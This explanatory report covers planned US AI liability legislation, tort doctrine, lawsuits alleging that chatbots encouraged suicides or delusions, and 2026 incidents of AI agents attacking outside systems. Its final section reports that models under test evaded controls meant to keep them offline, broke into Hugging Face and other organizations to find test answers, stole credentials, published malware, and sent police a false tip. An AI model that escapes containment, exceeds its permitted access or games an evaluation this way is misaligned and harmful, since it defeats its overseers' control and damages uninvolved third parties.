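# Democratic plans to clarify AI company liability for harms after the 2026 midterms

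## What Democrats announced and how liability law works now

The elections of 3 November 2026 gave Democrats control of both chambers of the US Congress from January 2027. Three days later, Reuters reported that Democrats were preparing a large batch of bills on artificial intelligence. Some would deal with liability, the legal responsibility to pay for harm. Injured people and bereaved families have already sued AI companies, and AI systems have broken into third parties' computers. US law has not settled which company, if any, owes the victims money.

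Courtney Rozen's Reuters article, which Claims Journal ran in full as *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), attributes the plans to lawmakers, congressional aides and advocates. Democrats intend to shield consumers from electricity costs that data centers drive up, require independent testing of advanced AI systems, and introduce bills "clarifying when AI companies can be held liable for harm" from their products. That phrase is the most specific description of the party's plan on liability. It is Rozen's paraphrase, and it is not attributed to a named Democrat or tied to a bill number. Any such bill would face a president who has repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules for AI.

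Of the Democrats Rozen named, only Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts had an office that discussed liability. Her deputy chief of staff, Francis Grubar, said she would pursue legislation clarifying that companies can bear responsibility when AI systems act in harmful ways. The others talked about different issues. Chuck Schumer of New York, the likely next Senate majority leader, listed energy costs among his priorities for 2027. Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wanted AI executives to testify under oath. Zoe Lofgren of California, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, spoke of responsible regulation that would still foster innovation. Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, had campaigned for an independent agency to police the industry.

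The two wordings differ slightly. A bill that clarifies *when* companies are liable could draw the line anywhere, including in the companies' favor, while a bill that clarifies *that* companies can be responsible starts from the position that they can be. Because both wordings are paraphrases, the difference is weak evidence of what Democrats intend, though Grubar's version does fit what Trahan had already published.

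### Lori Trahan and the CLAIM Act draft

On 7 October, four weeks before the election, Trahan released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act. In her press release, which Targeted News Service carried, she presented the draft as a way to hold AI developers accountable for harm that their agents cause. A developer is the company that builds or trains an AI system, and an agent is a system that acts on computers or online with little step-by-step instruction. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) said the draft aimed to "clarify liability" for developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* said it would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers.

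Reuters did not say which bill Grubar had in mind. The CLAIM Act is the obvious candidate because the sponsor, subject and verb match, but this is an inference, and Trahan could return in January with different text. The CLAIM Act is so far only a discussion draft, which is bill text that a member of Congress releases for comment before introducing it. Trahan had also released a discussion draft in June, for a broader federal AI framework, with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) explained that they wanted feedback from stakeholders, experts and the public first.

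That June episode is also a reason not to treat Trahan's text as the party's. She sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Reuters called her one of the party's leading voices on AI policy. In September she and Don Beyer of Virginia led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders, which her office announced as *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). But on the day the Obernolte draft appeared, three other House Democrats, Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, declined to support it. They complained in the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". That was a different bill, and they may well like the CLAIM Act better. Still, more than one group of Democrats is working on AI policy, and on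 the same day that Trahan released her liability draft, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate framework on catastrophic AI risks.

In the weeks after the election, prominent Democrats talked more about preventing harm from AI than about liability for it. Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, collected reactions from four senators on 25 November, after Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic feared the companies could not safely release their most powerful models. Mark Kelly of Arizona called for safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies. Brian Schatz of Hawaii thought it indefensible to wait until next year, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wanted Congress to step up, and Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, wanted a pause in advanced AI development. None of the remarks Mills quoted concerned liability.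 An Associated Press article of 4 December, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), also emphasized prevention and cited unauthorized cyberattacks by AI models as a cause of the alarm.

No Democrat appears to have published the text of a new liability bill between the election and early December 2026, so the drafts and bills from 2025 and 2026 are the best evidence of what the next Congress may consider.

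### What an injured person has to prove

Testing rules and examiners apply before a product does damage, while liability applies afterwards, through a lawsuit. The prospect of paying still gives a company a reason to take care beforehand. The usual lawsuit is for a tort, a wrong other than a breach of contract for which the injured person can sue for money. The person suing is the plaintiff, and the person or company being sued is the defendant. A tort suit is a civil case, so nobody goes to prison for losing one, and the plaintiff has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not.

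Suppose the brakes fail on a bakery's delivery van and it hits a cyclist, who breaks a leg and loses two months' wages. To win an ordinary lawsuit against the bakery, the cyclist must prove four elements.

**Duty.** The bakery must have owed the cyclist a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm certain people. This is easy to establish here because anyone who puts a vehicle on the road owes this duty to other road users. Duty can be the hardest point in new kinds of cases, because a judge who finds no duty dismisses the suit before a jury hears how the defendant behaved.

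**Breach.** The bakery must have failed to take reasonable care. Suppose a mechanic reported worn brake pads in March and the owner put off the repair until summer. The court would ask whether a reasonable business would have waited, considering how likely an accident was, how bad it would be and how much the repair would have cost.

**Causation** requires that the breach produced the injury. If the brakes failed because of a hidden crack that no repair in March would have uncovered, the owner's delay was careless but did not cause the crash. Courts also do not hold defendants liable for consequences that are too remote or that nobody could have foreseen.

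**Damage.** The cyclist must have suffered a loss that the law recognizes. A broken leg and lost wages qualify. A café that lost a morning's trade because police closed the street usually recovers nothing, since courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss in negligence cases. The same reluctance could affect a business that loses money because of an AI agent, if the agent injured no one and damaged no property.

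Nearly all of these points are uncertain for AI systems. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents settle who pays for damage by rogue agents or how careful companies must be when they develop such tools, which is the question of breach. Eastland also noted that a model's behavior depends on both its developer and its *deployer*, the business or person that puts it to use. This makes causation harder to establish. An engineer can take the van's brakes apart and find the worn pad, but a harmful output may result from several parties' actions without any part being broken. *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, an analysis by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, also lists causation among the areas where traditional product liability fits AI badly.

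### Four forms of liability

The suit against the bakery is for **negligence**, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under this rule, victims bear the losses from unavoidable accidents. If the owner had serviced the van on schedule and had no warning of trouble, there would be no breach, and the cyclist would bear the cost of the broken leg.

The cyclist might do better suing the van's manufacturer. **Product liability** law makes manufacturers and sellers answer for injuries caused by defective products. The cyclist is a third party who did not build, buy or use the van, but modern courts generally let injured bystanders sue. The cyclist must show that the van was defective. If this one van left the factory with a cracked brake hose, it had a manufacturing defect. If the hose was sound but every van of the model had it routed beside a hot exhaust pipe, that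 was a design defect. Plaintiffs often prove a design defect by pointing to a safer design that the maker could feasibly have used. If the manual didn't mention that the brakes overheat under a full load, that was a failure to warn. A maker can also be liable for breaking an express promise about the product.

Lawmakers have applied product liability terms to AI. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would allow claims against AI developers for design defects, failure to warn and breach of express warranty, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, one of the bill's two sponsors, compared AI to a defective toy car, for which parents can sue the maker. The comparison assumes that an AI system is a product, which courts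 have not settled.

**Strict liability** is liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless. People often confuse it with product liability, which is the area of law covering defective products. The two overlap because most states apply strict liability to manufacturing defects. If the brake hose left the factory cracked, the manufacturer pays even if it inspected every hose with the best equipment available. Design claims are also called strict, but a court that weighs the chosen design against a feasible alternative is judging something close to carelessness. Outside product cases, courts reserve strict liability mainly for a few activities, such as blasting, that stay dangerous however carefully people do them. If the bakery's van were carrying dynamite and exploded after a brake failure, many courts would make the carrier pay even if it had a spotless service record.

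Under strict liability, the plaintiff must still prove causation and damage, but doesn't have to prove that the defendant was careless. In a dispute about AI, carelessness could be the most expensive issue to argue, because the evidence about training, testing and known faults is in the developer's own files.

**Vicarious liability** is liability for another's wrongful act. Suppose the bakery did everything right, but the driver felt the brake pedal go soft at the second stop and kept driving to finish the round. The driver was negligent, and the bakery is liable too, because employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if they chose and trained those employees carefully. The bakery's liability depends on the driver's, so the cyclist must first show that the driver did something wrong. This rule is difficult to apply when software replaces the driver,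 since US law does not treat a program as a person who can commit a tort.

A plaintiff does not have to choose among these routes at the start. The cyclist can sue the bakery for its own negligence and the driver's, and also sue the manufacturer over the hose. Which claims succeed depends on the evidence.

### State courts and federal statutes

Almost all of this law belongs to the states. Judges made most of it case by case, which is called common law, and state legislatures add to it or trim it by statute. Ohio's supreme court can adopt a rule about defective products that Texas's supreme court rejects. Federal courts hear many tort cases, typically when the two sides come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake, but they have applied state tort law in those cases since the Supreme Court decided *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* in 1938.

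The law on AI therefore develops slowly and unevenly. The Fulcrum's *Who's Responsible When AI Causes Harm?*, a student-written policy brief, found no comprehensive federal law on AI liability in force as of April 2026, but a patchwork of state laws, so a person's protection depended on where they lived. According to the brief, this gap leaves many victims with no clear path to compensation. That is a fair description of the uncertainty, but existing law still applies without an AI statute, just as the cyclist's four routes exist in states that have never passed a law about vans.

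Congress could change current law by creating a federal cause of action, which is a legal ground for suing. Plaintiffs in every state would then have the same ground for suing and the same elements to prove. They could also sue in federal court regardless of where the parties live or how small the claim is. The AI LEAD Act would create a federal cause of action for product liability claims against AI companies.

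Congress can create a new federal claim without abolishing existing state claims, and an injured person can then plead both. Federal law displaces state law, an effect known as preemption, only where Congress intends it to or where the two conflict. A preemption clause may be the most valuable part of a liability bill for a company that sells the same model nationwide, but it could leave a plaintiff in a state with generous courts worse off than before.

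### What "clarify" could mean

A statute can clarify the law by confirming what courts would probably decide anyway. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that state tort law could already support accountability for AI. He said the common law is flexible enough for new situations. If Ohm is right, a confirming statute would change few final outcomes but would spare plaintiffs years of argument over whether a developer owed them any duty.

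Others doubt that there is a settled rule to confirm. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland it was unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for their instructions. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported a warning from Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston. If an agent did something that would be criminal for a person, Weil said, the law as it stands might hold nobody responsible. Where the law has such a gap, a bill that closes it extends liability, whatever its sponsors call it. By Stanciuc's account, Trahan's draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, which goes beyond restating negligence law. Ohm, who believes present law reaches AI, also urged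 Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

A law that limits liability would also clarify when AI companies are liable. The White House published a National Policy Framework for AI on 20 March 2026. According to The Fulcrum's summary, it would not hold developers responsible when others misuse their tools, and it would have Congress avoid open-ended liability. The administration has not always sounded so protective of developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But he was arguing for relying on existing liability law rather than new rules, and Hayum and Weil question the strength of existing law.

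Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a Senate draft that would expose developers to claims in negligence, strict liability and warranty, but would also preempt states' own regulatory frameworks for AI. An injured person could gain or lose protection under the bill, depending on how much their state offered before.

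## Deaths linked to chatbots and the lawsuits that followed

In the best-known injury suits against AI companies, families say a chatbot encouraged a relative to die by suicide or fed delusions that ended in violence. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have held a chatbot company liable for a death. Companies have settled some of the suits and are fighting the rest, so most public information about the chatbots' role in these deaths comes from plaintiffs' allegations.

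### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia of Florida sued in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Sewell had used Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, celebrities and professionals such as therapists. The defendants were the company behind the app, Character Technologies; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google, which both founders had left and later rejoined.

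The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) sets out Garcia's account. Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and the exchanges became romantic and sexual. Garcia alleged that he was addicted within a couple of months. He quit his basketball team and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the character he felt he had fallen in love with. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and exchanged a few last messages with the character moments before his death.

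Garcia's claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. She argued that the designers had made the characters dangerously humanlike. The characters stammered, appeared to type, and often insisted they were real people. The defendants replied that the First Amendment barred every claim and that the app was not a product. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

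On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the case go ahead, dismissing only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She kept Google in the case on two grounds. Garcia had alleged that engineers first built the underlying model at Google and that the app could not have existed without Google's cloud computing and chips, which could make Google liable as the maker of a defective component. Garcia also alleged that Google's staff had warned about the dangers of the model's predecessor, which could support a claim that Google knowingly helped to distribute a defective product. Google told Law360 that it strongly disagreed and that it and Character.AI were entirely separate.

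Conway assumed that these allegations were true without finding that they were, because a motion to dismiss asks a judge to end a case before anyone has produced evidence. The judge decides only whether the alleged facts would plausibly make the defendant liable. If the case survives, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses. The defendant can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide, and only after that comes a trial. Eric Goldman, a law professor and a critic of the decision, pointed out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Google or Character Technologies might have dealt with the employees' concerns before the app reached the public. Evidence of that would undercut the inference that Google knew the product was defective.

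A court filing of 7 January 2026 disclosed that Garcia had settled with all the defendants, who also settled four other cases, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The other suits came from families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and the filings did not disclose the terms, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or show good cause to reopen the case.

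The parties settled, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Her ruling does not bind other judges, but plaintiffs can cite it when arguing that their own cases should proceed.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the California cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. According to their complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it. They allege that the chatbot discussed suicide with him in detail, discouraged him from letting his family see how bad things were, and offered to draft a farewell note. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but that the company never ended the conversations. The Raines claim strict product liability for defective design and failure to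 warn, negligence, unfair business practices and wrongful death.

OpenAI denied liability in its November 2025 answer. It said that Adam had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use, which prohibit self-harm uses and use by minors without a parent's consent. The Raines' account and OpenAI's can both be largely true, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line and then continue the conversation that prompted the recommendation. Much of the dispute is about whether a reasonably designed product would have done so. No verdict or settlement in the case appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

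Seven more product liability suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy and litigation group that represents many of the plaintiffs, wrote in its *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) that the suits could grow into a mass tort, a large group of similar injury claims over one product. In one of the seven, the family of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin alleged that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after an upgrade to GPT-4o, the model then behind the chatbot, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

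In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve cases under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). A single San Francisco judge now handles the cases' shared issues before trial, including the allegation that GPT-4o is a defective product (Tech Justice Law, *Case Update*), but each family still has to prove its own case.

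Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported on 1 December that the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman. The family is that of Mathias Habib, who died in April 2026 at age 15. His father, Charbel Habib, alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor after Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, and then romanticized death. The suit claims that ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services when Mathias said he was suicidal, and that it later complied with his request to schedule posts that would appear after he died. Tech Justice Law filed the suit in October together with several others. Gibson (2026), in *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, listed the claims in three of them, which range from product liability and invasion of privacy to manslaughter and deliberately encouraging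 suicide.

Some of the newer suits have little to do with emotional attachment. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that kept her alive. They call this practicing medicine without a license, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Causation may be easier for them to prove than for the families in the suicide cases, because a neurologist can testify about what happens when a patient stops taking a particular drug.

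### Violence against other people

According to the lawsuits over her death, Suzanne Adams was harmed by a chatbot that someone else was using. In 2025 her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. His estate alleges that ChatGPT built a delusional world around him and convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him, Courthouse News reported. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, had sued OpenAI and Altman separately in San Francisco.

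OpenAI asked Richard Seeborg, the federal judge in the Soelberg case, to dismiss the suit or pause it while the state case ran. He refused on 13 April 2026 because he doubted that the state case would resolve every issue, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not decide whether OpenAI was responsible.

OpenAI uses a different defense when the user meant to hurt strangers. A woman has sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who carried out the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reported that OpenAI wants the suit thrown out, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. Courts rarely require anyone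 to protect a stranger from another person's crime unless they had a special relationship with the victim or the perpetrator, as a psychotherapist has with a patient.

The argument is harder to make once someone has warned the company of the danger. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend, recently released from a mental health facility, would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. A San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep his account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI said it had suspended the account the day it first learned of the situation, while her lawyer said it had refused to act for months. The order was temporary and did not rule on damages.

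States have also sued OpenAI. In June 2026, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, accusing the company of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and blaming it for suicides, mass shootings and other harms. Eight more states filed coordinated suits on 14 October. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). A state that sues over deception generally doesn't have to show that a chatbot caused any particular death, which is the hardest thing for the families to prove. But civil penalties usually go to the state, so these suits may do little for the families.

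### Product or service

OpenAI argues in the coordinated California cases that ChatGPT is a "software based service", according to filings quoted in the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If the court agrees, the families lose their strict liability claims, because product liability law does not cover services. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* gives a widely used definition of a product, which covers tangible things sold for use or consumption and other items that people buy and use in much the same way. A chatbot that runs on a company's servers and answers subscribers' questions may or may not meet that definition.

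In *Garcia*, Conway noted that courts do not usually treat ideas, words or images as products, and that they disagree about whether social media sites are products. She held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app and not from the ideas or expressions within it. The company's failure to check users' ages, for example, was a matter of app design, while a romantic message from one of the characters would presumably count as expression.

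Goldman thinks this distinction makes no sense. He argues that nobody can discuss what is wrong with an app without discussing what it does, and that its design is itself a form of expression. He also argued that an app could not be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment prevented the government from requiring them. That last argument weakened in June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites.

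His objection about design and content is harder to answer, and the California cases depend on it. The families mainly complain that OpenAI built ChatGPT to favor emotional intimacy over safety. Training a model to agree with its users is a design decision, but its effects appear only in the words the model produces. Conway did not say whether such training counts as design or content, so a judge who followed her test would have to decide. Judge Schulman does not appear to have ruled on the service argument yet.

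If the families lost on this point, they could still sue for negligence, which covers services too, but they would have to prove carelessness. Conway found that the *Garcia* defendants owed a duty of care because they had released an app that created a foreseeable risk of harm, which they were in a position to control. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects that plaintiffs will have to prove negligence anyway. He told Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would have to show that a company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

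### The First Amendment

The First Amendment can limit private lawsuits as well as government action, because a court that orders someone to pay damages for speech is using government power. Judges have relied on it to reject claims that a song or a film led someone to their death. In 1988, for instance, a California appeals court ruled against parents who blamed Ozzy Osbourne's music for their son's suicide.

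The *Garcia* defendants argued that people who use Character.AI have a right to receive what it produces. Conway accepted that the company could raise this right on its users' behalf, just as the Supreme Court once let a beer vendor challenge a law that discriminated against some of its customers. But the defendants also had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and Conway was "not prepared to hold" that it was "at this stage". They had compared the app to video games and social media, both of which the Constitution protects, without explaining how it resembled them.

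Several commentators thought Conway's reasoning was plainly wrong. Goldman wrote that stringing words together is the definition of speech, and that the real question is who is speaking. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argued that she was wrong. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, called her analysis cursory and noted that federal defendants have no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case.

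The critics are probably right that some court will eventually treat chatbot output as speech, and Conway's wording left her room to do so herself at summary judgment. Such a ruling would not necessarily protect the companies, because the First Amendment has never covered all uses of words. Someone who talks a particular person through a suicide may be committing a crime in many states. The cases that established constitutional protection for songs and films involved artists addressing the public, whereas a chatbot answers one person, often after that person has disclosed an intention to die.

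### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, is the main reason people rarely succeed in suing a social network over something another user posted. It bars treating an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

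OpenAI listed Section 230 among its defenses in its answer to the Raines' complaint. This defense is difficult because nobody else wrote ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI could argue that the model only recombines material from its training data in response to a user's prompt, so the substance comes from other people. But a company that is even partly responsible for content counts as its provider, so OpenAI would have to show that it contributed nothing to the text its own model composed. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that the law would not protect AI-generated content, and the National Law Review's article on the AI reckoning also considers the defense unlikely to succeed. No court appears to have decided the question, which did not arise in *Garcia* because the defendants there relied on other arguments.

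The defense is also hard to combine with a First Amendment argument, because a company that calls the chatbot's words its own protected speech comes close to admitting that it created them. Goldman thought this might explain why the *Garcia* defendants invoked their users' right to listen, which let them avoid saying who the speaker was.

### Proving that the chatbot caused the death

A family has to show that the person would probably have lived if the company had acted differently. In most of these cases, the person was already struggling and had other influences. Sewell Setzer had been diagnosed with anxiety, and OpenAI says that Adam Raine's suicidal thoughts began before he used ChatGPT. Many state courts have also treated suicide as the person's own independent act, so an earlier wrong does not count as the legal cause of the death. The usual exceptions cover defendants who had a special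 responsibility for the person, such as hospitals and jails, or who caused the mental condition that led to the death. By emphasizing addiction and delusion, the families bring their claims closer to the second exception.

The plaintiffs have time-stamped records of the conversations, a kind of evidence that is rare in suicide cases. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, told Axios that courts do not always need to examine how an AI system works to assign liability. She gave the example of a driverless car that runs a red light, where a court may infer fault from that fact alone. Similarly, a transcript in which a chatbot helps a child plan a suicide may persuade a jury that the company breached its duty of care, without any testimony about how the model works. The transcript is weaker evidence of causation, because it cannot show what the child would have done if the chatbot had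 refused.

Garcia said that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the danger, and Conway let the failure-to-warn claim proceed based on that statement. The defendants could have questioned her about that at trial. Goldman wondered whether a parent who did not use the app would have seen a warning.

### The parents before the Senate

On 16 September 2025, Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In her written testimony, Garcia (2025) criticized design choices, including a memory feature that she said captured a psychiatric profile of children. She also objected to Character Technologies treating her son's conversations as trade secrets. Raine said a homework helper had become a confidant and then a "suicide coach". A Texas mother, testifying as Jane Doe, said Character Technologies had tried to force her family into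 private arbitration under terms that her son had supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100.

Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, argued that the first reform should be to let victims sue. He and Dick Durbin, the committee's senior Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act later that month. Durbin said that allowing these lawsuits would force AI companies to build their products with safety in mind.

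However, all three parents had already sued, and Garcia had defeated most of a motion to dismiss four months earlier. Their testimony is therefore poor evidence that the courts are closed to families like theirs. It better shows how much a company can do to keep a case from being decided in public, which supports a federal law on arbitration, liability caps and access to chat logs at least as strongly as it supports a new right to sue.

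### What a federal statute would need to settle

Congress could end the dispute over whether AI systems are products or services by defining them as products, as the AI LEAD Act would. That definition alone would leave Conway's distinction in place. Congress would also have to specify whether the way a company trained a model to talk can count as a defect. Otherwise, defendants could concede that ChatGPT is a product and still argue that the families are complaining about its words.

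Section 230 is an ordinary statute, so Congress could amend it to exclude text that a company's own model generates, but the First Amendment would still apply. A bill that imposed liability for what chatbots say about death would invite a constitutional challenge. One aimed at age checks, engagement features or the failure to end a dangerous conversation would be easier to defend, though the courts would still decide whether it was constitutional.

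Proving causation depends more on evidence than on definitions. A statute could give families a right to the complete chat logs. It could also let them prove causation by showing that the chatbot was a substantial factor in the death, even if it was not the only one. Congress would also have to decide whether the law protects only users or also non-users like Suzanne Adams, and whether plaintiffs can sue a company that supplied the model or the computing power, as Google allegedly did for Character.AI, along with the company whose name is on the app.

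## AI agents that broke into outside systems and the gap in current law

In 2026, AI agents that companies were testing broke into outside organizations' computers. No human appears to have chosen the targets, so laws on hacking and negligence are hard to apply. The known losses are small compared with the deaths in the chatbot lawsuits, but the incidents prompted debate in Washington over liability for agents.

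### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July, the company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company did not yet know whose system it was. The system had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not say how much this work cost.

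Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could exploit security weaknesses, with some of their safeguards reduced. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers to the test. They also used accounts on four other services.

OpenAI shut down the research model that drove most of the intrusion, notified the owners of the other services and gave Hugging Face access to OpenAI models for defensive work. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI also used three million hours of chip time on its own investigation. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) cites experts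 who valued that time at between $4 million and $15 million. Neither company appears to have announced any compensation for Hugging Face.

### Anthropic's models and three more organizations

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, the company disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into three organizations, in incidents going back to April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment.

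At the first organization, Claude took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the organization's real data. The second was a security company. Claude had published malicious software, and 15 outside systems, including one of the company's scanners, ran it in about an hour. Claude then used credentials from the scanner to get further into the company's systems. At the third, a model compromised an online application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

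Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day its review began, and started notifying the victims four days later. The two it had reached by the time of the disclosure had not noticed the break-ins. The company promised closer monitoring and an outside review, but gave no figure for the victims' losses. A later search of 481 million transcripts found four models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic now requires testing partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without safeguards.

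### The false police tip and the British test

On 18 July another Claude model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

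Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, two days before making it public. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The department called the delay unacceptable, but no investigator appears to have wasted time on the tip. Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal tests, began changing its training, and notified the government agencies involved in this and similar cases. The White House's AI task force responded on 9 October by warning developers to disclose such incidents immediately.

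The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in July. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it had deliberately given agents internet access and disabled some safety filters. The institute's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), reported 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. One target was a software developer, who refused a malicious contribution from Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. The institute found no resulting harm. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it planned real-time monitoring and tighter network controls, and searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behavior.

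Meta also disclosed that one of its models had exploited a weakness at another company after a testing error put the model online. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that these incidents had different causes but that nobody was monitoring the tests. That failure matters legally because a victim can sue over carelessness.

### The federal hacking law

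The Hugging Face break-in is the most useful of these incidents for testing current law, because OpenAI has admitted its models were responsible and described its mistakes. Hugging Face does not appear to have sued.

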